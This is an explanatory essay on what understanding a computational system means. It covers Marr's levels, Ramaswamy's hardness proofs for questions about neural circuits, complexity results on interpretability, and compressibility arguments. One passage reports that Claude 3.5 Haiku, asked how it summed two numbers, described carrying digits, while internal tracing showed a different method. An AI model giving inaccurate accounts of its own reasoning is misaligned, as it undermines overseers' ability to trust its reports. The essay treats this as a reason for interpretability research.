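# What it means to understand a computational system: answering questions about it, or describing briefly what it computes and how

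## What is left to understand when every part of a system is known?

A computational system is a set of connected parts that turns inputs into outputs by definite steps. Examples include microprocessors, circuits of nerve cells and artificial neural networks. Neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about what it takes to understand such a system, but for much of that time a lack of data obscured the disagreement. Nobody could record every cell in a working brain, so it was natural to suppose that a complete record would be enough to understand the brain.

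Artificial neural networks test that supposition. Each is a program built from many simple units. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network may recognise faces or translate French, though no person chose its weights.

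Here the complete record exists. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, went through the inventory: researchers know every connection, the dynamics of every unit, the rule that trained the network and every example it met on the way, and they can run virtually any experiment on it. A meaningful understanding of how these networks work "still eludes us" all the same, they wrote, and so does a suitable benchmark for it. (A later test of neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor ran into much the same gap.)

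The networks have since grown enormously, and their developers still report this gap in understanding. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, networks trained on vast amounts of text. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that outsiders are often surprised to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work. He compared training a network to growing a plant, where the grower supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot foresee the exact shape. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described much the same position and reported that every leading developer now had a team trying to work out what its own models were doing.

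*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) comes close to saying that nothing is left to understand. It argues that engineers trained the network on examples they never turned into rules, and asked for the statistically most efficient route to the answers, however inelegant. It therefore calls looking for rules inside the network "nonsensical", though it grants that interpretation has some use as a makeshift. The essay is right that training does not guarantee tidy rules, but a network may still contain them, and researchers seem to have found some in a few cases.

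### Why a perfect simulation is not enough

Gao and Ganguli imagined a model of a brain circuit that was correct down to the ion channels (pores that let charge in and out of a nerve cell) and the vesicles (packets of the chemicals that nerve cells use to signal to each other). The model also predicted behaviour. They argued that if running it were the *only* way to get a prediction, people would be reluctant to say that they understood how the behaviour arises. Each run settles one case, so anyone who wants to know about the next case must run the model again, and until then is hardly better off than someone who waits to see what the animal does.

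Gao and Ganguli took their test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a physical theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Their example is fluid flow. The Navier-Stokes equations govern the motion of liquids and gases, and solving them for a particular pipe or wing usually takes a computer. But anyone who has studied fluids knows a good deal about the flow beforehand, for instance that water speeds up where a pipe narrows.

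Feynman credited the idea to Paul Dirac, in a passage that the web page *Paul Dirac* (2015) reproduces. Dirac considered that he understood an equation when he could work out the characteristics of its solution "without actually solving it". "Maybe he exaggerated," Feynman told the magazine *Omni*, in an exchange reproduced in the physics mailing list thread *What comes first, the equation or the explanation?* (2011). He suggested that people may need experience solving equations before they can understand them. If so, people may still learn from a simulation, even though having one does not yet amount to understanding.

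Gao and Ganguli hoped for a hierarchy of simplified models of the brain, each able to predict the main features of behaviour at its own level of detail. People who build such a hierarchy learn which biological details matter for a given behaviour. They may not need to know every part of the brain to do it. In many experiments, the activity of hundreds of recorded neurons varies along only a few dimensions, so a few combined measures capture most of it. Gao and Ganguli showed mathematically that if the patterns of activity lie at random angles to the individual neurons, the number of recorded neurons needed to recover this simpler picture grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity. They report that data from the motor cortex supported this prediction.

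In 2015, researchers could state a few general results about artificial networks without running them. One was that saddle points, flat places on the error surface from which some direction still leads downhill, affect the course of training more than local minima, from which no direction does. This result applies to networks in general, but nobody can tell from it what a particular trained network does.

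In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model receives a network's weights as text and cannot run the network, so the task is closer to reading a program than to watching one run. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on small networks that encode simple games. Astra reliably recovered the layout of the games from a list of about seventeen thousand numbers, but it missed much of the mechanics, such as which action whacks a mole in a Whac-A-Mole game. Qwen3.8-27B did far worse, and found that game's three-by-three grid in only 3 of 10 runs.

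Astra seems to pass Feynman's test, because it produced true statements about those networks without running them, and the test requires only that one can say "something". But this may not amount to understanding, since a person who knew where the moles appear but not how to hit them would hardly claim to understand the game.

### Two ways to make the test exact

Feynman's wording leaves open what a person must be able to say about a system, how fast, and at what length. Two standards are more specific. One requires answering questions about the system, and the other requires describing briefly what it computes and how.

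Someone meets the **question standard** for understanding a system if they can quickly answer a set of questions about it that was fixed in advance. They meet the **description standard** if they have a short, accurate account of what the system computes and by what algorithm. Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy has defined the question standard mathematically. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) hold that meaningful understanding has so far always needed a compact description.

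Simulation alone meets neither standard. A person with a simulator can quickly find out what a system outputs for a given input, but to find out whether any input would produce a certain output, they can only try inputs one after another. A simulator therefore fails the question standard if the list includes questions of that kind. It would pass if the list held only questions about single runs, which is one reason the choice of list matters so much. A simulator fails the description standard because a program that copies every part is about as long as the parts list, and a reader who finished it would still not know what the algorithm was.

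### Behaviour, algorithm and Marr's three levels

A system's input-output behaviour is which output it gives for each input. Its algorithm is the sequence of steps it takes to produce that output, together with the form in which it holds information along the way. Systems with the same behaviour can use different algorithms. For example, two systems can give the same sum for every pair of numbers but calculate it by different steps.

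To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers who traced the same sum inside Claude 3.5 Haiku saw no carrying. Instead, one path produced a rough estimate of the total while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two then combined. For example, if the estimate places the total between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95.

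Nobody could tell from a list of correct sums which of these methods produced them. Asking the model does not help either, since Claude, when asked how it got 95, describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers had to look inside the model to see the difference. Anthropic estimates that its technique for doing this captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, so the two-path account is probably incomplete.

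David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, built the distinction between behaviour and algorithm into a scheme that much of neuroscience still uses. He explained it with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982).

The top level, the *computational theory*, is an account of what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions are enough to define addition.

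The middle level is *representation and algorithm*. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or 100101. Decimal notation makes powers of ten easier to spot than powers of two, binary does the opposite, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Even after the notation is chosen, several procedures for arithmetic are possible, such as carrying.

The bottom level is *hardware implementation*, the physical parts. A cash register full of transistors may follow the same algorithm as a child with a pencil. Marr also gives the example of an unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set.

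Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not of organization. They are three kinds of question about the same system, rather than parts of different sizes such as molecules, cells and brain regions. The answers constrain each other only loosely, so some phenomena call for an explanation at one level in particular. Hardware mostly explains the afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb. When the Necker cube, a line drawing, seems to flip between two orientations, some bistable circuit in the brain must be involved, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the drawing equally well.

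Marr gave most weight to the top level. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the shapes of feathers and wings make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he also complained that early artificial intelligence researchers had mistaken working programs for theories, and that they could often find out whether a program would handle a given case only by running it, which is bare simulation.

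Marr's three levels are not the only scheme. Marr and Poggio had earlier counted four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, separating mechanisms from the hardware that realizes them. Thirty years after Marr's book, Poggio (2012) proposed an updated scheme in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*. The description standard draws on the upper two of Marr's three levels, which cover what the system computes and the algorithm it uses.

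### Description length

Judging whether an account is short requires a way to measure its length. The description length of a thing is the number of symbols or bits needed to state it in a given language. A string of a thousand digits that repeats 01 has a very short description, "write 01 five hundred times". A thousand coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself. A thing is compressible if it can be restated far more briefly with nothing important lost.

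Most strings cannot be compressed much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, and each description can stand for only one string. In any fixed description language, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

A printed table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The recipe for carrying takes a few lines and works for numbers of any size. The two agree on every input they share, but their lengths are almost unrelated.

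The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Thirty-seven takes two symbols in decimal notation and six in either binary or Roman numerals. For general-purpose programming languages, the difference is limited, because a translator program of fixed length converts any description in one language into a description in the other. That added length matters little for long descriptions, but it can matter a lot for accounts short enough for a person to keep in mind.

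### Polynomial and exponential growth

The question standard also needs a measure of "quickly". Time in seconds depends on the machine, so computer scientists look instead at how the number of steps grows with the size of the system, *n*. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and in exponential time if it grows like 2ⁿ.

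The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. A procedure that takes *n*³ steps for *n* neurons would take about 27.5 million steps for the worm, which a laptop can complete in well under a second. But an experimenter who wanted to know the effect of silencing every possible combination of neurons, and had no better method than trying each one, would have to test 2³⁰² combinations, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵⁵ times the present age of the universe. Adding one neuron would increase the steps in the *n*³ procedure by about one per cent, but it would double the number of combinations.

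Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "quickly". A procedure that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use, and an exponential one can be practical when *n* is 10. People still use the convention because the polynomial procedures they find tend to have small powers.

We can introduce three more terms from the same theory using a box of electronics. The box has *n* switches on the outside, one lamp, and logic gates connecting the switches to the lamp, and we have its complete wiring diagram.

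- **P** is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. "Is the lamp on when the switches are set like *this*?" is in P: one works through the gates in order.
- **NP** is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time. "Does *any* setting of the switches turn the lamp on?" is in NP. Whoever claims that the answer is yes can name the setting, and anyone can check it against the diagram. To find such a setting is another matter, and the obvious method is to go through all 2ⁿ of them.
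- **NP-complete** questions are the hardest in NP. Every question in NP translates, in polynomial time, into any one of them, so a polynomial-time algorithm for a single NP-complete question would yield one for all of NP. The question about any setting of the switches is NP-complete.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete question. Most computer scientists expect that none exists, meaning that P and NP differ, but they have no proof. NP-completeness also describes the worst case. Because the lamp question is NP-complete, no known method answers it quickly for every box, but it can be answered quickly for many boxes, including some very large ones.

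## What does it mean to understand a system by answering set questions?

Experimenters who want to understand how a brain circuit produces a behaviour need a way to tell when they have finished. Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy proposed one because he wanted to count the experiments needed to reach that point. In *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits* (2018), he took the ability to answer questions about a thing quickly as a mark of understanding it, and chose one question that anyone who fully understands a circuit should be able to answer. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019), he used six such questions.

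Ramaswamy considers a single animal performing a single task, such as recognising an odour. The experimenters decide in advance what counts as performing it correctly, so every trial is either correct or incorrect. He also assumes conditions that few laboratories can meet. The experimenters know the complete wiring, they can record every neuron and stimulate or silence any combination of neurons, and the brain is in the same state at the start of every trial. If the questions are hard to answer under these conditions, they will be at least as hard in a real laboratory.

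In Ramaswamy's formal definition, an understanding can be any string of symbols derived from the circuit, provided its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of neurons. It could be a theory or just the raw data from a small set of experiments. Formally, he calls a notion of understanding *comprehensive* if someone who has the string can answer at least one of the six questions in polynomial time, which is a lenient test.

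### Sufficient circuits and vital neurons

The terms in the six questions are easiest to learn from a toy circuit with four neurons, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The behaviour occurs when *a* is active together with either *b* or both *c* and *d*.

- A **degenerate circuit** is a set of neurons that is enough for the behaviour: silence all the others and the behaviour still occurs. Of the sixteen possible sets, five qualify: {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*}, {*a*, *c*, *d*} and the whole circuit.
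- A **minimal degenerate circuit** has no smaller degenerate circuit inside it. There are two, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*}.
- A **minimum degenerate circuit** is one of the smallest possible size. Here that is {*a*, *b*}.
- A **vital set** shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit, so silencing the whole set is certain to abolish the behaviour. A vital set of *k* neurons is a *k*-vital set. The only 1-vital set is {*a*}.
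- A **minimal vital set** has no smaller vital set inside it. {*a*, *b*} is vital but not minimal, because silencing *a* alone would do. The minimal 2-vital sets are {*b*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}.

Neuroscientists have long looked for such sets, usually without using these names. Ramaswamy cites an experiment in which animals performed a learned movement without their motor cortex, so the rest of the brain contains a degenerate circuit for that movement. In fruit flies, silencing two cell types, T4 and T5, abolishes the fly's reflex response to movement around it, so those cells appear to form a vital set.

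These are the six questions, with the answers for the toy circuit:

| Question | Answer for the toy circuit |
|---|---|
| 1. Find a degenerate circuit of size *k*, or report that there is none | For *k* = 3, {*a*, *b*, *c*} is one; for *k* = 1 there is none |
| 2. Find a minimal degenerate circuit of size *k*, or report that there is none | For *k* = 3, {*a*, *c*, *d*}; for *k* = 4 there is none |
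| 3. Find a minimum degenerate circuit | {*a*, *b*} |
| 4. Find all the 1-vital sets | {*a*} |
| 5. How many minimal *k*-vital sets are there? | One for *k* = 1, two for *k* = 2, none for larger *k* |
| 6. Find a minimal *k*-vital set, or report that there is none | For *k* = 2, {*b*, *c*} |

In 2018, Ramaswamy asked only for the neurons that belong to every minimal degenerate circuit, which is the same as asking for the 1-vital sets.

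### Why a fast general method probably does not exist

A researcher can test all sixteen combinations of four neurons, but the worm's 302 neurons have too many combinations to test. Still, a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. In Ramaswamy's example of route planning, the number of possible routes between two places can grow exponentially with the size of the map, yet a standard algorithm finds the shortest one in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of locations. As far as anyone knew, the six questions could have had a similar shortcut.

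Ramaswamy used *reductions* to show that they probably have none. A reduction quickly turns any case of problem A into a case of problem B whose answer yields the answer to A. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A, so if A has no fast method, neither does B.

For problem A, he took CLIQUE, which is NP-complete. In everyday terms, it starts from a list of which guests at a party know each other, and the question is whether there are *k* guests who all know one another. Problem B is whether a neural circuit contains a degenerate circuit of a given size. The recipe builds a neural circuit out of the guest list:

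1. Each guest gets a neuron, and two-way connections join the neurons of guests who know each other. A sensory neuron sends signals to all the guest neurons, and a motor neuron receives signals from all of them. The behaviour is the firing of the motor neuron.
2. When the stimulus arrives, the sensory neuron fires once, which makes every unsilenced guest neuron fire.
3. A moment later, a guest neuron fires again, but only if at least *k* − 1 of the neurons connected to it fired in the first round.
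4. The motor neuron fires if it receives two rounds of *k* spikes, or if all the guest neurons fire at once. It never fires when fewer than *k* guest neurons are active.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the experimenter silences all the guest neurons except those of Ann, Bob and Carol. If all three guests know each other, each neuron receives one spike from each of the other two, all three fire again, and the motor neuron fires. If Ann and Bob are strangers but both know Carol, their neurons receive only one spike each and do not fire. Carol's neuron then fires alone in the second round, and the motor neuron does not fire. So the three guest neurons, together with the sensory and motor neurons, form a degenerate circuit exactly when the three guests all know each other.

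With *k* fixed at 3, a computer can check every trio. The problem becomes hard when *k* grows with the number of guests. A method that could always quickly find a degenerate circuit of *k* + 2 neurons, or rule one out, would also solve CLIQUE quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Ramaswamy concludes that, unless P = NP, any general method will sometimes need exponentially many experiments.

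That is slightly too strong. If P and NP differ, no method runs in polynomial time, but a method's running time could still grow faster than every fixed power of *n* and more slowly than 2ⁿ. Ruling that out requires a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which is also unproven. The bound also applies to the experiments and the calculations between them combined. Someone with unlimited time to calculate could work out every answer from a complete description of the circuit, without experimenting on the animal.

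For the same reason, a perfect simulation does not remove the search problem. Ramaswamy points out that his proofs still hold if experimenters replace the animal with an exact computer copy of the circuit that they can manipulate at will.

The theorem is about how hard it is to *acquire* an understanding. Ramaswamy chose questions with short answers, so every circuit has some compact string from which a reader could answer them, such as a list of the answers. But we lack a method that quickly produces such a string for every circuit.

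He used versions of the party circuit for most of the other questions. For minimal vital sets, he started from another NP-complete problem, the hitting set problem, in which one looks for a small group of people that includes at least one member of every committee. The toy circuit is a small case of this problem, with committees {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*}. Neuron *a* belongs to both, and without it one needs *b* and either *c* or *d*.

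Finding the 1-vital sets in the toy circuit takes only four experiments, each silencing one neuron to see whether the behaviour stops. This method works in any circuit where silencing more neurons never restores a behaviour that has stopped. Ramaswamy's proof depends on a circuit where silencing one guest neuron stops the behaviour, but silencing every guest neuron outside a group of *k* mutual acquaintances restores it. To show that a neuron is vital in that circuit, experimenters have to rule out every such way of restoring the behaviour.

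### How many experiments fit into a lifetime

Ramaswamy also estimated how many experiments are feasible. He compared the lifespans of nine animals, from the worm to the elephant, with the number of neurons in each, assuming one experiment per second throughout the animal's life. Most of these animals have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A person has roughly 86 billion neurons, and 80 years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, so an experiment on each neuron would take more than thirty lifetimes. Even at a tenth of a second per experiment, it would take more than three lifetimes.

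The worm lives for two or three weeks, which is more than a million seconds. At one test per second, that would be enough time to silence each of the 45,451 pairs among its 302 neurons, but not each of the about 4.5 million trios.

For a large brain, then, a method is usable only if it needs fewer experiments than there are neurons. Ramaswamy offers one question that such a method can answer. He defines a *quasi-minimal* degenerate circuit as a degenerate circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal from the circuit stops the behaviour. The circuit's other neurons may be superfluous.

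To find one, the experimenters put all the neurons in some order and imagine silencing them one after another until none is left. The behaviour occurs at the start and not at the end, so it must stop at some step. They test the halfway point. If the behaviour still occurs, they continue with the second half of the sequence, and otherwise with the first half. Each experiment halves what remains, so a brain with a hundred billion neurons takes about 37 experiments.

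How much they learn depends on the order in which they silence the neurons. If they silence the toy circuit's neurons in the order *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*, two experiments lead them to {*a*, *b*}, with *b* as a breaking point, which is the best possible result. In the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, two experiments lead them to the whole circuit, with *a* as a breaking point, so they learn that *a* matters but nothing about the other three. Ramaswamy suggests rules of thumb for the order, such as silencing the most active neurons first, but no rule can guarantee a small circuit.

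### Worst cases and real brains

The hardness theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no fast method works on every circuit (if P and NP differ), and Ramaswamy calls this limit an important caveat. He still finds it natural to expect circuits with more complex jobs to be at least as hard as those in his proofs, which look simple because they only pass a signal from stimulus to response. He adds that even for easier circuits, experimenters have only one lifetime to work in.

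If the circuits only looked simple, I would not put much weight on the first part of that reply, because Ramaswamy built them to contain CLIQUE, and a brain doesn't have to contain anything like it.

A circuit can do something complicated and still be easy to analyze. The limit of one lifetime is a better argument because it does not depend on the worst case, but it does not rule out methods that need only a few dozen well-chosen experiments.

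The reviewers for *eLife*, a biology journal, made the same point in their June 2020 decision letter on *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*. They accepted the proof and thought the issue extremely important, but noted that the worst case may not be typical of brains. 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, is hard only within a narrow range of parameters. They also noted that the phrase "in general" could be misread, because it means "in the worst case" to a computer scientist and "most of the time" to a neuroscientist. They asked for an analysis of more realistic circuits and suggested a model in which removing any neuron makes performance worse. They thought this was probably close to how brains behave, although one of them occasionally heard of animals that did better after losing two brain areas than after losing one. The proof about 1-vital sets depends on this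 kind of rescue.

Ramaswamy had tried to make his circuits more lifelike. Real neurons rarely have so many two-way connections, so he showed how to add other neurons until such connections make up as small a share as one likes. Brains also don't seem to contain large groups of neurons that are all connected to each other, so he replaced the direct connections with small relay circuits. His circuit for counting minimal vital sets is made of separate modules, and the question is still hard, although other researchers had hoped that modules would make brains easier to analyse. These changes address objections to the circuits' structure, but they do not show how often a brain contains a hard case.

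A research note from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology describes a framework for finding the neurons essential to a behaviour with far fewer experiments than the traditional approach of disturbing one type of neuron at a time. The framework is consistent with the theorem, which allows for fast methods that work on some circuits.

Ramaswamy's paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Sciety, a website that collects reviews of preprints, lists it as in revision at *eLife*.

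### Questions about a network's decisions

Ramaswamy speculated that a similar barrier might exist for artificial networks, but he did not prove it. Other researchers had started from a different sort of question, about why a model gives a particular answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, illustrate it with a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask for any of the following:

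- **Minimum change:** what is the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of the paper's features that guaranteed rejection, whatever the rest of it was like? The answer might be that it had more than ten pages and a small font.
- **Counting completions:** how many of the possible papers that share certain features with this one would the program accept?

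Barceló and colleagues asked these questions about three kinds of model, all of which turn a list of yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no decision. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart of checks on the features, in which no path repeats a check. A *perceptron* is a single neural-network unit whose answer depends on whether the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A *multilayer perceptron* is a neural network with several layers of units. They define one kind of model as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first kind than for the second.

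| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P is the counting version of NP. For the box of switches in the previous section, the #P question is how many settings turn on the lamp, rather than whether any does. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP question could be answered in a single step. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP.

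The first two questions are easy to answer for a perceptron because its features act separately. One can rank them by how strongly each pushed towards the decision, then reverse the strongest to find the minimum change, or keep the strongest to find the minimum sufficient reason. The counting question is harder because it amounts to counting the selections of weighted items whose total weight stays below a limit, though for perceptrons there is a fast way to get a close estimate. A multilayer perceptron can imitate any arrangement of logic gates, so the box with the lamp can be turned into a network, and any question that is hard to answer about the box is also hard to answer about the network.

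These results agree with the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. Which of the simpler models is easier to interpret depends on the question, because questions about sufficient reasons are easier to answer for perceptrons and counting questions are easier for decision diagrams. Barceló and colleagues also found, under a further unproven assumption and a limit on the size of the weights, that the minimum-change question is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer networks. All of these results, like Ramaswamy's theorem, describe the worst case.

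### Questions about the parts of a network

Researchers who study trained networks often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard this search is for multilayer perceptrons. They considered Ramaswamy's networks too abstract to be informative about artificial ones, so they proved their results independently, but several of their questions closely resemble his. For example, their *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output by itself, much like his degenerate circuit.

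Finding a sufficient circuit of limited size for one given input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to work for every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Part of the reason is that checking a candidate on one input takes a single run, while checking it on all inputs means covering 2ⁿ cases for *n* yes-or-no features, unless there is a shortcut. Keeping the network shallow does not help. Several other searches are also NP-hard, including finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

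Accepting an approximate answer, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest, does not always help. Ramaswamy left open whether it would help with his questions. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that a related task of understanding circuits cannot be approximated either, and Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for the smallest sufficient circuit under several definitions of "approximate".

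Some of their questions are easy to answer. A *gnostic neuron* responds strongly to every input in one set, such as pictures of somebody's grandmother, and to none in another. A researcher can find such neurons by running all the inputs through the network and recording each neuron's activity. A search much like Ramaswamy's also finds quasi-minimal circuits easily, at least for a single input.

Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain some disappointments with automated circuit discovery. A popular algorithm removes one component of a network at a time, as long as the behaviour changes little. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Its circuits should therefore contain superfluous parts and fail on untested inputs, and researchers have observed both. The explanation is plausible, but a worst-case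 theorem cannot show that it is right for any particular trained network, because training might produce networks in which good circuits are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

The NP-complete searches can still be translated into problems for which computer scientists have general-purpose solvers that often work well in practice. Later papers extend this kind of analysis. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers models that combine several smaller ones, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate contributions, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

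### Who chooses the questions

Ramaswamy chose his six questions himself and presented them as examples rather than a complete list. The *eLife* reviewers agreed that experimentalists often ask questions like these, but they were "not ecstatic about the questions". All six are about which neurons a behaviour needs or can do without, not what the circuit computes. The experimenters also choose the behaviour, and they need not understand anything their yes-or-no test leaves out.

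Whether we can understand a system in this sense depends largely on these choices. Experimenters who ask for a degenerate circuit of a given size may face an exponential search, while those who accept a quasi-minimal one need about 37 experiments for a brain of a hundred billion neurons. If the list could include any question about any program, no method could answer them all, however long it ran. The result of comparing a perceptron with a decision diagram also depends on whether one asks for reasons or for counts.

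A list of questions can still suit a particular purpose. A surgeon who wants to avoid damaging a patient's speech has good reason to ask about vital sets, and an engineer who wants to shrink a network has good reason to ask for the smallest sufficient circuit. The philosophers Bas van Fraassen and James Woodward have also tied explanation to the questions people ask. But an answer that helps the surgeon may not help the engineer much, and the question standard gives no way to decide which of them understands the system better.

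Barceló and colleagues concede that their ranking depends on which queries one picks, and they leave defining interpretability without specific queries to future research. The *eLife* reviewers told Ramaswamy that most people define understanding directly, without a list of questions, much as the description standard does.

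## What does it mean to understand a system through a short description?

Lillicrap and Kording begin by observing that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. People who work with neural networks understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but none of them can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights.

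Lillicrap and Kording think the difference lies in length, which is why they hold that understanding has so far needed a compact description. They leave open that humans or other intelligent beings may one day learn to reason about things that have no short description, and they don't claim that a short description is always enough. Their practical reason for wanting one is leverage, since someone with a compact description can vary it and apply the same idea to a new problem. (The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has also tied understanding to compression.)

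### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording use tic-tac-toe to explain compressibility. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses.

Go has more than 10^(10⁴⁸) possible games. Even counting only reasonably probable games, with perhaps 800 moves and 100 options at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰. To single out one of these, a player would need more than 5,000 facts that each rule out half of the remaining games. Nobody knows a compact way to judge who is ahead in a given position. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to reduce the game to rules, but any small set of rules leaves out a lot about how to play better.

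The number of games is weaker evidence than it looks, because a game with a vast number of possible plays can still have a short winning strategy. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games explodes as the heaps grow, yet the perfect strategy fits in a sentence: write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and whenever possible leave an even number of 1s in every column. The better evidence about Go is that people have looked for a short strategy for centuries and failed. (Exhaustive search is short and perfect, but nobody could ever carry it out.)

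Lillicrap and Kording also argue more generally that a system that performs as well as people do must have absorbed much of its knowledge from the world, and that if the world has no short description, neither does the system. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, and it seems unlikely that anyone is born knowing them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know megabytes about each. A short model can work where the world is simple, as in Lillicrap and Kording's example of the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the gaze steady while the head moves.

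This is a good argument that a *complete* description of a knowledgeable system must be long, but it is less convincing as an argument that a description of the algorithm must be. An encyclopedia may fill thirty volumes, but one can explain in a sentence how to look something up in it. If a trained network kept its facts separate from its procedures, a person could describe the procedures briefly and leave the facts as a list. The balloon example doesn't show whether networks do this, which is an empirical question.

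### Marr's Type 1 and Type 2 theories

David Marr had considered the same possibility four decades earlier. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the solutions of information-processing problems into two types.

A problem has a **Type 1 theory** if one can state its computational theory, the top of Marr's three levels, separately from the algorithms that solve it. Marr's example is Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The theory is the same whether a computer runs the Fast Fourier Transform step by step or an optical device uses light to do the analysis in parallel.

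A problem has only a **Type 2 theory** if many processes solve it by acting at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr's candidate for such a problem was protein folding. A long chain of amino acids moves about in a fluid, and at each moment only a few of the possible interactions between its parts matter, but those few are decisive. If most of the interactions matter at some point during the folding, a simplified theory that leaves some out will fail. The most promising work at the time simulated all the processes together until the chain settled. AlphaFold, a trained network, now gives biologists excellent predictions of the final shape, but it has not given them a short theory of folding.

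In a footnote, Marr describes a spectrum of problems, since not all of them fall neatly under one heading. A problem's place on the spectrum depends on how far one can treat the processes involved separately.

Marr also warned that researchers may miss a Type 1 theory that exists, because a large, clumsy program that works can hide the key to it under "small administrative decisions". They may also cling to a clean theory where none is right. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only when certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. The theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr preferred a messier account with many grouping processes, some of which favored vertical or horizontal arrangements for no apparent reason. He suspected that English grammar might be similar, with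 a neat theory that often predicts correctly but doesn't describe what goes on in the head.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks trained on rich tasks have only what Marr called Type 2 theories. Marr's first warning then applies to their suspicion, and they accept something like it. They grant that someone may find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, and say that engineers could use it to write down a strong Go network without training one.

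### The shortest possible description

So far "short" has meant short compared with the weights. The usual way to make it exact is Kolmogorov complexity. Choose a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length in bits, and *U*(*p*) is what the computer *U* prints when it runs *p*. The weights of a trained network, written out one after another, form a string, so they have a Kolmogorov complexity too.

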